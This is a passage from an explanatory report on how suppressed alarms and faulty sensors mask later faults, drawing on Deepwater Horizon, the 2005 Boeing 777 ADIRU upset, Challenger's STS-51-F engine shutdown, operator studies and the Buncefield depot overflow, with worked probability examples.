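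Transocean responded that the rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms, all tested, in good condition and not bypassed. It also released part of an inspection report from that April. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* quotes the report as finding no gas detectors in a fault or inhibited condition "other than units being serviced". That exception is important for masking because a detector being serviced may not report a gas leak near it.

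Transocean's and Williams's accounts may partly describe the same settings. Konrad (2010), in *Critical Alarms*, argued that the rig's alarms were both monitored and inhibited. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* similarly said that an inhibited detector still worked but would not set off the general alarm. If so, Transocean and Williams could both be telling the truth, because the bridge would have been monitoring alarms that the rest of the rig would not hear. This doesn't settle how many detectors the crew had inhibited that night. The Coast Guard also says that someone had to start the general alarm by hand, so it is unclear how much the inhibited setting changed.

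The evidence about a second bypass is also mixed. The Coast Guard concluded that the crew had bypassed a system meant to keep gas from reaching a source of ignition by cutting off electrical power if ventilation safety features failed. Someone had told the chief electrician that the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way, but this is hearsay.

The clearest sign of masking comes from an audit for BP in September 2009, seven months before the accident, which found two flammable gas detectors and seven fire detection devices out of order. The fire and gas panel in the drill shack, where the driller works, showed numerous active alarms and faults and indicated that someone had overridden part of the system. According to the Coast Guard report, these conditions made the detection system inoperable, and the driller and his assistant on duty at the time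 did not know about them. A new fault on that panel would have appeared among the many alarms already showing.

How much the suppressed alarms contributed to the disaster is uncertain. The Coast Guard's report lists the bypassing of gas alarms among the deficiencies that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. The Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told* reports that a Coast Guard admiral was more cautious before Congress, testifying that such deficiencies "may have contributed" to the disaster's scale. The admiral's wording fits the evidence better, since the bridge did receive gas alarms and the crew did not act on them in time.

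### How well the usual safeguards work

Suppression is hard to avoid in a large plant or data centre. Without it, a broken sensor can keep a shared alarm window lit for weeks, and a single outage can send an engineer a thousand messages. The risk depends mostly on how many alarms people suppress, for how long, and whether anyone can still see them.

Keeping a silence narrow is probably the best safeguard, because unrelated alarms keep working from the start. In the db7 example, the narrowest silence let through alarms for three of the four real faults. This approach requires little more than a minute of thought and decent labels, but it doesn't help with a fault that the broken sensor itself was supposed to detect.

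An expiry time limits how long a shelved alarm can hide a fault. If operators can shelve an alarm for at most eight hours, and a second fault is equally likely to begin at any moment during that time, the fault will stay hidden for four hours on average. But if the sensor needs a part that takes three weeks to arrive, operators will have to shelve the recurring false alarm about 63 times. Shelving it becomes a habit, and they may not check whether the latest alarm is false. OPC UA lets a system block operators from restarting a running timer, but they can still unshelve the alarm and shelve it again.

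A visible list helps people find forgotten suppressions. WinCC OA shows the number of shelved alerts, suppressed alert settings and items in maintenance mode, and updates these counts every 30 seconds. It also has a panel that lists the entries in each category. The counts alone have the same weakness as a fault count, and they also don't change when a suppressed alarm becomes active. A more useful list would put active suppressed alarms at the top. OPC UA makes this possible because the software keeps tracking alarms while they are suppressed. This would not help with a sensor stuck in alarm, because its alarm would always be at the top.

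Reviewing the list at shift change involves someone who did not set the suppression and may ask why it is still there. With twelve-hour shifts, a fault that begins at a random time would wait six hours on average for the next review, and one that begins just after a handover would wait almost twelve. The review also works only if the people handing over know what the display means. On the Deepwater Horizon in September 2009, the panel in front of the two men on duty already showed the faults, but neither man knew what the display meant.

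## How redundant systems treat a sensor they have already excluded

Some systems can ignore a broken sensor automatically. They have several sensors measuring the same quantity, and logic that compares the readings, excludes one that looks wrong and continues with the rest. Engineers call this redundancy management. A single fault then does so little harm that people can leave it unrepaired for months or years. The next fault can cause trouble, because its effect depends on how the logic treats the sensor it has already excluded.

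### Voting with one channel out

In a voting system, each channel (a sensor with its own wiring and electronics) compares its reading with a limit and votes on whether to trip, which usually means shutting something down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists two-out-of-three voting among the arrangements that process plants use most. In this arrangement, the system trips when any two of its three channels vote to trip, so a single broken channel can neither cause nor prevent a trip by itself.

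Suppose each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing to respond in an emergency, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses the trip if at least two of the three fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

If three independent channels each have a 1% chance of failing to respond, and two must vote to trip, the chance of a missed trip is about 3 in 10,000. If a technician bypasses one channel for repair, so that it cannot vote to trip, and the rule still requires two votes, both remaining channels must respond. The chance of a missed trip then rises to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which is about 67 times as high as before and about twice as high as for a single channel with no backup.

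The technician could instead set the channel to "tripped", which gives it a permanent vote for tripping, so one more vote is enough to trip the system. The system then misses the emergency only if both remaining channels fail. The chance of that is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is lower than with all three channels working.

The drawback is more false trips. If each channel also has a 0.01 chance of tripping falsely during the repair and staying tripped, the false-trip figures are the missed-trip figures in reverse.

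| State of the three channels | Votes needed from working channels | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| One bypassed | 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| One set to "tripped" | 1 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Kenexis lists the rate and cost of false trips among the factors a designer has to weigh, and both give a plant a good reason to prefer the bypass. But a bypass makes the system more vulnerable to a second fault without making that fault easier to see. A channel that can no longer respond often looks the same as a working one that detects no hazard, so the plant could run with no working trip until somebody tests it. Designers can also have a bypass change the voting rule so that one vote out of two is enough. An operator who knows only that a channel is "bypassed" can't tell which row of the table applies.

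A fourth channel makes it easier to choose between bypassing a faulty channel and setting it to "tripped". If two of four channels must agree, the chance of a missed trip is about 0.000004. Bypassing one channel leaves two-out-of-three voting, at 0.0003, and setting it to "tripped" leaves one-out-of-three, at 0.000001. The B&W Owners Group, an association of companies with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, argued in a submission to the NRC that plants should be free to leave a faulty fourth channel bypassed indefinitely, as several already could. The argument is fair on these figures, as long as nobody bypasses another channel in the meantime.

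All these figures are valid only if the channels fail independently. The NRC described a reactor design in which three channels drew their power from only two sources. Losing one source would have cut power to two channels and to the circuitry for bypassing their signal. If a common cause has even a 0.001 chance of disabling both remaining channels, the missed-trip figure in the last row of the table rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and most of that comes from the shared risk.

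The same notice warns that "tripped" is not always the safe setting. The plant's rules allowed one channel to be set that way, but a failure in another channel could then have kept certain safety systems from working. The table assumes that a trip is always the right response to an emergency, but a plant with several safety systems may need one to start and another to hold off.

### The Boeing 777 upset of 1 August 2005

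The Boeing 777 has more elaborate redundancy. Its air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) supplies airspeed, heading, acceleration and other data to the flight computers, autopilot and displays. The unit contains six accelerometers, six gyroscopes, four processors, three power supplies and six modules for sending out data. Its makers designed it to keep working with a broken part in any of these groups.

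On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777 left Perth for Kuala Lumpur. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset event* (2007), describes what happened 18 minutes later, as the aircraft climbed through about 36,500 feet. Within a fraction of a second, the vertical acceleration reported by the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) went from a normal 1 g upwards to 2.3 g downwards, and the sideways and forward figures also jumped. The aircraft pitched up to nearly 18 degrees and climbed to about 41,500 feet, while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain's display showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and to a stall at the same time.

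The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, then commanded more thrust, and he pulled the levers back. He also tried to disconnect the autothrottle, but the crew left its arming switches on, so it could re-engage by itself. When the crew tried the autopilot again, the aircraft pitched up and climbed another 2,000 feet. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed 35 minutes after the upset began. The ATSB recorded no injuries or damage.

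Engineers later read the fault codes stored in the ADIRU and found four failures.

| Date | Failure inside the ADIRU | New message |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2001 | Accelerometer 5, which then gave a falsely high output | Maintenance message |
| 16 November 2004 | Processor 2 | None |
| 30 May 2005 | Gyroscope 1 | None |
| 1 August 2005 | Accelerometer 6 | Status message to the pilots and another maintenance code |

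The message from 2001 indicated only that the unit had an internal failure, and it was latched, so it stayed set. According to the ATSB, neither the processor fault nor the gyroscope fault would have added anything to it. Both were probably masked, since either would presumably have set the message if accelerometer 5 had been healthy. But they seem to have been harmless, because the ATSB's explanation of the upset includes neither.

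The airline's records show the maintenance message only from 31 May 2005, the day after the gyroscope failed and almost four years after the accelerometer did. The ATSB does not explain the gap. The earlier records may be incomplete, or something may have cleared the message, perhaps one of the software updates of January 2003 and January 2005, before the gyroscope fault set it again. In that case, the new message signalled the gyroscope fault, which masked the older accelerometer fault.

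### How the failed accelerometer came back into use

In June 2001 the ADIRU stopped using accelerometer 5, as its designers intended. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical system was switched off and on again. The on-board maintenance computer still had a record of the failure, but the ADIRU's start-up software did not read it. So after a restart, the software that chose sensors for the flight controls no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed.

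This had no visible effect for years, presumably because the software did not need accelerometer 5 while the others were working. When accelerometer 6 failed, the software correctly excluded it but at the same moment let accelerometer 5 back in, even though accelerometer 5's output was still far too high. The ADIRU marked the resulting figures as valid and sent them to the rest of the aircraft.

The navigation software in the same unit also used acceleration data to calculate ground speed and position, and its results stayed correct throughout the flight. Four of the six accelerometers still worked, and the ATSB concluded that good acceleration data had been available inside the ADIRU all along.

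A status message about the ADIRU appeared roughly one second before the upset, so the failure of accelerometer 6 was not masked. But sometime between 2001 and 2005, the flag on accelerometer 5 had stopped affecting the flight controls, and no message reported this. The status message did not describe the fault, so the pilots could not have learned from it that a sensor with a four-year-old failure was now influencing the controls.

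Every version of the software up to that date contained the error. In version 03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. Version 04, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier and exposed the error again. From then on, the software could also reinstate a part after a passing fault if it detected no further faults. This is sensible, because a brief fault would otherwise leave the aircraft without a sensor until the next repair. But it also means that exclusion is no longer permanent, so designers have to be sure that the software can distinguish a recovered sensor from a broken one.

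In April 2005, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 777-200 and 777-300 Series Airplanes* (2005) required a software change because an ADIRU had displayed wrong headings. According to the FAA's account, which Shore Guy (2005) copied to a pilots' forum in *777 Emergency AD*, the order moved airlines from version 03 to the newer version 06 or 07. Four weeks after the upset near Perth, the FAA ordered them back to version 03. RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control* quotes the agency's explanation that nobody had known of the problem because the newer versions had caused no earlier incident. The April order did not cause the upset, because that aircraft had been running version 07 since January.

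Going back to the earlier version also meant that pilots would have to handle a known fault by procedure while the manufacturer repaired the software. The text in the Federal Register (2005) required airlines to add instructions for possible heading problems to the flight manual. The corrected version, 08, was ready in November.

### Permission to postpone the repair

The airline broke no rule by flying with a faulty ADIRU. Boeing told the ATSB that the maintenance message marked the first failure in a part of the unit, and that a second failure there would produce a status message for the pilots. Only the status message required the airline to act, and it then had three days to replace the unit. According to the dispatch guide, the next failure at that stage could shut the ADIRU down.

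Before the status message appeared, each airline could decide when to replace the unit. Some replaced it as soon as they saw the maintenance message, and others waited. Honeywell had published a method in 2003 for estimating how likely a status message was to follow. Airlines were weighing the risk of a delayed flight, and according to Boeing they made the decision "on an economic basis, not a safety basis".

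The reasoning was sound but incomplete. The failed part was a spare, included so that airlines could postpone repairs, and the unit could meet its requirements without it. The rule was based on the number of working parts, and plenty remained when the upset happened. But it also relied on the untested assumption that the software would keep excluding the broken ones.

The airline had opportunities to replace the unit or find the faults. In November 2000, it had removed a different ADIRU showing the same maintenance message. In January 2005, after a message about invalid navigation data, technicians reset the system, checked it and found no faults, although accelerometer 5 and processor 2 had both failed by then. The check presumably tested whether the ADIRU as a whole was working, and a redundant unit should pass such a test even with two broken parts.

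### The missing checklist and the comparison that helped

Unlike Boeing's other aircraft, the 777 had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, because its designers expected the ADIRU to exclude a bad input without any action from the pilots. If several sources of air data failed, a message would direct the crew to a table of reliable settings. That message did not appear at Perth because the fault was in the accelerometers. A low-airspeed message did appear, but its entry in the pilots' handbook only described the condition and gave no steps.

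The pitch and roll indications and the standby instruments were correct throughout, but the crew could not tell this at the time. They checked their speed and altitude with air traffic control, a source outside the aircraft.

The aircraft also had a secondary attitude air data reference unit (SAARU), with its own four accelerometers and four gyroscopes. The primary flight computer compared the SAARU's acceleration figures with the ADIRU's and used a mid-value selection, which generally means taking the middle of several values so that an extreme one isn't used directly. The ATSB found that this reduced the first pitch-up and prevented a more severe upset.

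Boeing kept this protective comparison even though engineers had judged it unnecessary after analysis and testing during development indicated that the ADIRU could not produce such wrong figures. But the dispatch rules allowed a 777 to fly with its SAARU out of service, so an airline could legally have flown one with a faulty ADIRU and no working backup. Eight days after the upset, Boeing recommended against flying without a working SAARU. The airline later told its crews to check for accelerometer faults before each flight and, if they found one, to make sure the SAARU was working.

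The ADIRU's manufacturer searched its records and found four earlier cases in which two accelerometers had failed in a unit of this type. None had led to a report of wrong output. Most accelerometers read zero when they fail, which looks like steady flight, but accelerometer 5 had failed to a high value. The four cases were weak evidence that the design could survive a double failure, because none involved the kind of failure that would have exposed the error. Still, anyone who had studied them before August 2005 might reasonably have concluded that it could.

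### The case against hiding the first fault

Johnson and Holloway use the upset to argue that fault-tolerant software can hide failures from the people who depend on it. They acknowledge that pilots have fewer checklists to consult and mechanics can postpone minor repairs until a scheduled visit. But the aircraft may lose its backup components one by one while everyone continues to rely on them. When a later failure occurs that the software can't mask, the crew may have no training or checklist for it, because the designers assumed that the software would handle it.

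Their argument fits the pilots' experience well. The 777 had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because its designers trusted the redundancy. The argument fits the mechanics' experience less well. The aircraft had been logging a message for at least two months, and mechanics could read it on the ground, but they had no reason to act on it and no detail about how many parts had failed.

Johnson and Holloway point out that a redundant unit, the SAARU, probably spared the crew something worse, and they do not reject redundancy. They recommend giving crews some view of the hidden faults wherever designers can't guarantee that the software will handle them. This has a drawback, because leaving such information out made the 777 cockpit simpler, and Boeing wrote in its handbook that no set of checklists could cover every combination of failures.

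In December 2006, Boeing added a checklist for unreliable airspeed that tells pilots to rely on pitch and thrust. This avoids part of the problem because pilots can use the checklist without knowing which sensors have failed, or in what order. A general procedure like this seems more useful in the air than a list of failed modules, which would help a mechanic more.

### Testing for a second fault

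The upset required an accelerometer to fail with a high output, the ADIRU to exclude it, the ADIRU to restart, and another accelerometer to fail, in that order. The manufacturers had tested the software to the certification standard of the time, but none of their tests followed this sequence. The standard called for tests against the original requirements, which did not include the sequence.

The order in which components fail can matter, so n components have n(n − 1) possible two-failure sequences to test. That is 30 for the ADIRU's six accelerometers and 600 for its 25 modules.

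| What the tests cover | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Each of 25 modules failing alone | 25 |
| Every ordered pair of modules | 600 |
| The same pairs, with and without a restart in between | 1,200 |
| The same again, if each module can fail in two ways | 4,800 |
| Every ordered sequence of four modules, with no restarts | 303,600 |

The last row is the number of possible sequences of four failures, which is how many the Perth aircraft had. Testing all of them on real hardware would be impractical, but testers can get most of the benefit from a much smaller set by pairing only parts of the same kind, since those stand in for each other. The ADIRU has 84 such pairs. Testing each pair with and without a restart, and with two kinds of failure for each part, takes 672 tests, and a simulator could probably run them all. These tests would have included the sequence that led to the upset. They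 would still miss an error that depended on different kinds of parts failing together, such as a processor and an accelerometer.

Johnson and Holloway suggest that the designers may have thought the sequence too unlikely to test, but they treat this as an assumption because confirming it would require commercially sensitive design records. Requiring a restart between the two faults hardly makes the sequence less likely. An airliner's electrical system restarts many times in four years, so nearly every long-standing fault in an ADIRU will be followed by a restart before the next fault occurs.

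The manufacturer tested version 08 by making several parts fail, cycling the power and checking all the outputs, which directly addresses the memory of past faults. In the ATSB's description, the power cycle came after the failures, whereas in the aircraft it came between them. The manufacturer may have tested that order too, since the ATSB says only that the tests "included" the procedure it describes. The two manufacturers also reviewed the software with additional analytical tools and found no other problem of the same type.

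### Excluded sensors on a Space Shuttle launch

The Space Shuttle's main engines are a clearer example of why order matters. Each engine had two sensors measuring the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine that drove its high-pressure fuel pump. If the gas became too hot, a computer shut the engine down to keep it from destroying itself. The computer permanently excluded, or "disqualified", any sensor with an impossible reading, above 2,900 degrees Rankine (about 1,340 °C). A broken sensor that read between the shutdown limit, or "redline", and that value counted as a vote to shut down.

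Howell (1987), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle*, listed 12 possible histories for one engine. In two of them, the same pair of sensor faults leads to opposite results:

| What goes wrong first | What goes wrong next | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an impossible reading | The other falsely reads above the redline | Shuts down, although nothing is wrong with it |
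| One sensor falsely reads above the redline | The other gives an impossible reading | Keeps running, with no protection against overheating |

Howell estimated the chance of each at about 0.0003 for a single 520-second engine firing. Testing the two faults in only one order would reveal only one of these dangers.

The sequence in the top row occurred on Challenger's flight STS-51-F on 29 July 1985. NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) describes how one of the two sensors on engine 1 began to drift two minutes after liftoff. At 3 minutes 41 seconds the other sensor failed and the computer excluded it, which left the computer relying on the drifting sensor alone. That sensor's reading crossed the redline at 5 minutes 43 seconds, and the computer shut down a healthy engine.

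Unlike on the 777, the exclusion worked correctly here, and the sensor that failed outright stayed out of the calculation. But the system had only two sensors, so the computer relied entirely on the other one, which was already failing in a way that the computer could not distinguish from real overheating.

Flight controllers in Houston could tell that the pump was not overheating, despite the sensor readings. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the space centre's newsletter, explains that a hot pump would have changed the position of an oxidiser valve, which had not moved. The engine's discharge pressures were also normal, and these sensors had failed on earlier flights.

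After the shutdown, the system automatically switched off the temperature limits on the other two engines so another bad sensor couldn't stop them. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, had the crew switch the limits back on at about seven minutes, when the shuttle could have reached a runway in Europe on one engine. A minute later, the shuttle had passed the point where it could lose another engine and still dispose of the external fuel tank safely, and from then on it had to reach orbit.

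At 8 minutes 13 seconds, a sensor on engine 3 read too high. Howard had now lost three sensors out of six. She called for "limits to inhibit", the crew turned the switch, and the two remaining engines ran until their planned cutoff, about a minute and a half later. Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned and completed its mission.

NASA's two accounts differ on how close engine 3 came to a false shutdown. According to the newsletter, the engine's last good sensor recorded a temperature near the redline. According to the mission report, that sensor stayed within its limits. Both can be true, because a reading can approach the redline without crossing it. Tom Holloway, head of the flight directors' office (not the co-author of the paper on failure masking), said that Howard's call could have saved the shuttle, but that nobody could be sure the sensor would have shut the engine down.

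Howard's decision also carried a risk. If a turbine had really overheated in that last minute and a half, no computer would have stopped the engine, and a controller would have had to notice and react. Howell's study is a strong argument against flying that way as a rule. For a whole flight with the type of sensor that had caused most of the trouble, he estimated these risks:

| Temperature protection | Chance of undetected overheating | Chance of a false shutdown |
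|---|---|---|
| On for the whole flight | 0.000016 | 0.0011 |
| Off for the whole flight | 0.033 | None from these sensors |

If both outcomes are equally bad, leaving the protection on reduces the total risk by a factor of 29. The two risks were much closer when Howard made her call. Howell's rates imply a roughly 0.2 percent chance that one of the two engines would really overheat before cutoff, and a roughly 0.1 percent chance that engine 3's remaining sensor would shut it down falsely. On average rates alone, she might have done better to leave the limits on. But three of the six sensors had just failed in one flight, so the average failure rate was probably far too low for the other three, and her other data showed no sign of a hot engine.

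Howard could make that judgment because she could see each sensor separately and compare it with other measurements of the same engine. Her team had also rehearsed a very similar engine failure three days before launch. The 777's pilots had one status message, which did not name the failed part, and no checklist for what they were seeing.

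## How operators read an instrument they know is faulty

On the Challenger flight, Jenny Howard could discount bad temperature readings because she had other measurements of the same engines. Operators elsewhere may have only one instrument and a note that it is unreliable. If it gives an odd reading, they naturally attribute it to the fault they already know about. They are usually right, and each time they are, they have a little more reason to assume the same next time.

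### When it is reasonable to blame the known fault

Suppose a tank overfills in one shift out of 1,000, and its level gauge always reads high when this happens. A working gauge also gives a false high reading in one shift out of 10,000. Over 10,000 shifts, the operators would see ten true high readings and one false one, so a high reading would be real about 91 percent of the time.

Then the gauge develops a fault that makes it read high in one shift out of five. The ten overfills still produce ten true readings, but the operators now also see about 2,000 false ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that any one high reading is real:

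10 ÷ (10 + 1,998) = 0.5 percent

An operator who blames the fault will be right about 200 times for every time she is wrong. But the high reading is still weak evidence of an overfill, because it raises the chance of one fivefold, from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. On these figures, a check is worth making if an unnoticed overfill would cost more than about 200 times as much as the check. A large petrol spill would cost far more than the labour for 200 ten-minute walks to the tank.

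A little more information can change the answer a great deal:

| What the operator sees | Real overfills in 10,000 shifts | False readings in 10,000 shifts | Chance that the overfill is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading on a healthy gauge | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| High reading on the faulty gauge | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| High reading on the faulty gauge that lasts an hour, when only 1 in 100 of its false readings lasts that long | 10 | 20 | 33% |
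| High readings on both the faulty gauge and a healthy second gauge | 10 | 0.2 | 98% |

The hour-long reading is far more worrying because the known fault rarely produces one, whereas a real overfill always would under the table's assumptions. So the operator needs to ask whether the known fault would produce this particular reading. A log entry that lists the gauge only as "unreliable" doesn't help her answer that.

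A gauge stuck at a normal level gives the same reading whatever happens in the tank. In this example, a normal reading on a healthy gauge rules out an overfill, but the chance of an overfill is still one in 1,000 after the operator reads the stuck one. She is unlikely to investigate, because the reading doesn't look odd.

NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), a review of research on faulty control-room electronics, discusses a similar case in which the instrument measures the water level in a pressurizer, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure. NRC considers an operator who trusts the sensor, and the table adds one who ignores it and assumes the level is normal.

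| State of the level sensor | Level has dropped, operator trusts sensor | Level has dropped, operator ignores sensor | Level is normal, operator trusts sensor | Level is normal, operator ignores sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Stuck in the normal range | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Failed low | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Failed high | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

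The operator who ignores the sensor is right whenever nothing has happened. That is true on most days, so her record will look excellent until the level drops and she misses it. The operator who trusts the sensor makes more varied mistakes, and can be right by luck if the sensor fails low just as the level falls.

Operators can also mistake a sensor fault for a plant fault. In another of NRC's examples, an operator tries to raise the pressurizer level and sees no change on the display. He may conclude that a pump or valve has failed, when the level is actually rising and the sensor is stuck.

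### Reactor crews with missing and wrong readings

Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, tested how professional crews cope with bad instruments in a study published in 2019. Two crews each ran five accident scenarios in a simulator. One scenario had no instrument failures. In the other four, some readings were missing or wrong, with medium degradation in two and high degradation in two. The accidents included a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks into the separate water circuit that feeds the turbine.

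The crews noticed the failed instruments in most of the scenarios. According to the NRC, when crews missed them, they were concentrating either on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that didn't depend on those instruments. They then had trouble forming an overall picture of the accident. Instrument failures also led crews to use the wrong procedures.

Crews typically detected a fault after someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew and they compared it with other instruments. Sometimes a crew did something that should have changed a reading, such as opening a valve, and saw that the reading stayed the same. This test is useful for an instrument already marked as faulty because it shows whether the instrument still responds. But it requires the crew to disturb the plant, and a sensor that responds may still be badly calibrated.

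Even when the crews found the problem, they were confused at first and took longer to manage the accident. They also reported less trust in the displays when information was wrong than when it was missing. This is probably because an operator can see exactly which reading is missing when a space is blank. A wrong number looks like any other, so once she has found one, she has reason to doubt the other readings, even correct ones.

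This would support blanking the display of a sensor that has failed completely. But if the fault is partial, blanking stops the operator from seeing whether the reading has changed. Marking the value as suspect and leaving it visible would preserve that information, though the Halden study did not compare the two approaches.

The study had only two crews, so the researchers could analyse the results only qualitatively and could not estimate how often operators miss a bad instrument. Each crew also went through all five scenarios. By the last one they probably expected some instruments to be wrong, which would have made them more alert than a crew on an ordinary night shift.

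### Telling a sensor fault from a process fault

Comparing instruments works only if there are enough of them. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested this by asking four groups of 11 college students to run a simulated pasteurisation plant and diagnose faults introduced in either the sensors or the process. Two groups had a conventional diagram of the plant with readings on it. The other two had an "ecological" display, which uses graphics to show how the readings relate to one another. For each type of display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had the minimum set, with software calculating the missing values.

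| Display | Full set of sensors | Minimum set of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Best of the four, and the only group not below 50% correct | Worst of the four, below 50% correct |
| Conventional | In between, below 50% correct | In between, below 50% correct |

Extra sensors helped both groups, but they helped much more with the ecological display. With the minimum set, the ecological display lost its advantage, though it may have been no worse than the conventional one, since the difference between them was not statistically significant.

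A simple tank explains why the extra sensors matter. Suppose water flows in and out at 5 cubic metres an hour, so the level is steady, and the tank has a cross-section of 20 square metres. The level gauge then starts to drift upwards by 0.1 metres an hour. If the tank has no inflow meter, the software works out the inflow from the other two readings:

inflow = outflow + (area × rise in level) = 5 + (20 × 0.1) = 7 cubic metres an hour

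The operator sees a rising level and an inflow greater than the outflow. The level and inflow readings are both wrong, but they agree because the software calculated the inflow from the level. With a real inflow meter, she would see the level rising while the inflow and outflow were equal, which is impossible unless an instrument is wrong or water is getting in some other way.

The same tank shows how a known fault could mask a later one. Suppose the tank has all three sensors, and a technician removes the inflow meter for repair. The software replaces its reading with a calculated value. The operators can still run the tank, but they can no longer make the comparison that would have exposed a drifting level gauge. Reising and Sanderson did not test this sequence, but their results suggest that it would be hard to diagnose, because removing the meter leaves only the minimum set of sensors.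 NRC suggests making calculated values look different from measured ones, which would at least let operators know that agreement between the readings means little.

People can often run a process well without understanding what is wrong with it, so they may have little reason to investigate. *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999), a dissertation on the same simulated plant, found that sensor failures did not appear to harm people's control of a steady process. It also found that their diagnoses were less accurate when the software derived values from distant sensors.

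On a display that combines many readings, one broken sensor can also obscure the working ones. In the 1990s, Neville Moray and colleagues tested a display for nuclear plants that joined values from 35 sensors into a single curve. It generally helped people detect and diagnose faults. But when one sensor failed, the curve became so distorted that it was very hard to interpret, even though the plant was normal. On ordinary dials, the other 34 readings would have remained usable. The researchers did not measure how much the distortion harmed diagnosis, but anyone who had learned to ignore the distorted curve would probably have missed a further change in it.

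Most of this evidence comes from students running very simple systems. The NRC cautions that trained operators in a real control room might behave quite differently. They know their plant far better, but they also have hundreds of sensors to compare. Neither the Halden study nor Reising and Sanderson's set out to test a second fault in an instrument that people already knew was faulty. The participants had to discover the first fault themselves.

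### Warnings about a suspect instrument

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to an alarm that has often been false. The Bayesian example suggests that some of this is sensible. Continuing to rely on an instrument after a warning that it may be wrong is the opposite mistake, and it can be just as dangerous. Two experiments with a simulated juice factory tested it directly.

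Youmans and Ohlsson (2005), in *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, asked 181 psychology students to mix juice from two holding tanks without overheating a third. The screen showed every temperature both as a colour and on a gauge. Each student practised with only one display, then learned that the other gave the same information and that they should switch to it if they had trouble. In some groups, either the colours or the gauges failed about halfway through each round and showed the liquid in the holding tanks as cool, whatever its real temperature.

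Between 60 and 70 percent of the students completed the first round when the instrument they had not practised with failed, about the same as with no failure. Only 6 percent of those trained on colours and 23 percent of those trained on gauges completed it when the instrument they had practised with failed, even though the correct temperatures were on the screen the whole time. Those rates had risen to 36 and 50 percent by the third round.

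In *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2006) tested whether the students had simply not noticed the fault. They trained 102 more students on the colours and divided them into three groups of 34. The first group had no fault, the second had faulty colours, and the third had faulty colours and a prominent warning. The warning paused the simulation, drew arrows between the colours and the gauges, and flagged a potential mismatch. It reappeared at every step after the fault began.

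| Round | No fault | Faulty colours | Faulty colours with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% succeeded | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% | 32% |

The warning did not help, and it probably did no harm, since the difference was two students in the first round and seven in the third. In their earlier experiments, Youmans and Ohlsson had found that students who failed a round tended to add less juice at each step in the next one. These students were using the same failed method more cautiously, and most still relied on the faulty instrument. Practising finding a faulty instrument beforehand improved students' results in general but did little to make them switch.

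The warning showed that there was a mismatch but not which instrument was wrong, so a student who read it still had to work that out. A warning that the colours were faulty might have worked better. The pilots of the Boeing 777 near Perth had a similar difficulty with conflicting speed warnings, though at much greater risk. The students had also presumably used the factory for less than an hour or so, and had nothing to lose. An operator who has put up with a bad gauge for months may distrust it much more readily. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the cry-wolf effect, but it is a good reason not to assume that a flag will make people stop using a familiar instrument.

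### Buncefield, December 2005

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The petrol formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded. More than 40 people were injured, nobody died, and the fire lasted five days. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in England and Wales, describes two failed protections on the tank. Staff knew that one was unreliable but not that the other was out of action.

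Tank 912 held 6 million litres, and a gauge displayed its level in the control room. The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, which they called "stowing". At other times they called in a contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking.

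The tank also had an independent switch, set above the gauge's alarm levels, which was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Motherwell had fitted it in July 2004. The switch had a test lever, and a padlock had to hold the lever in the working position after a test. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the inoperable position after a test or fall into it. None of the depot's own staff knew the padlock mattered.

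| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:50 p.m., 10 December | Petrol begins to flow into tank 912 |
| 3:05 a.m., 11 December | Gauge sticks while the tank continues to fill |
| 5:37 a.m. | Tank overflows |
| 6:01 a.m. | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump, and the vapour explodes |

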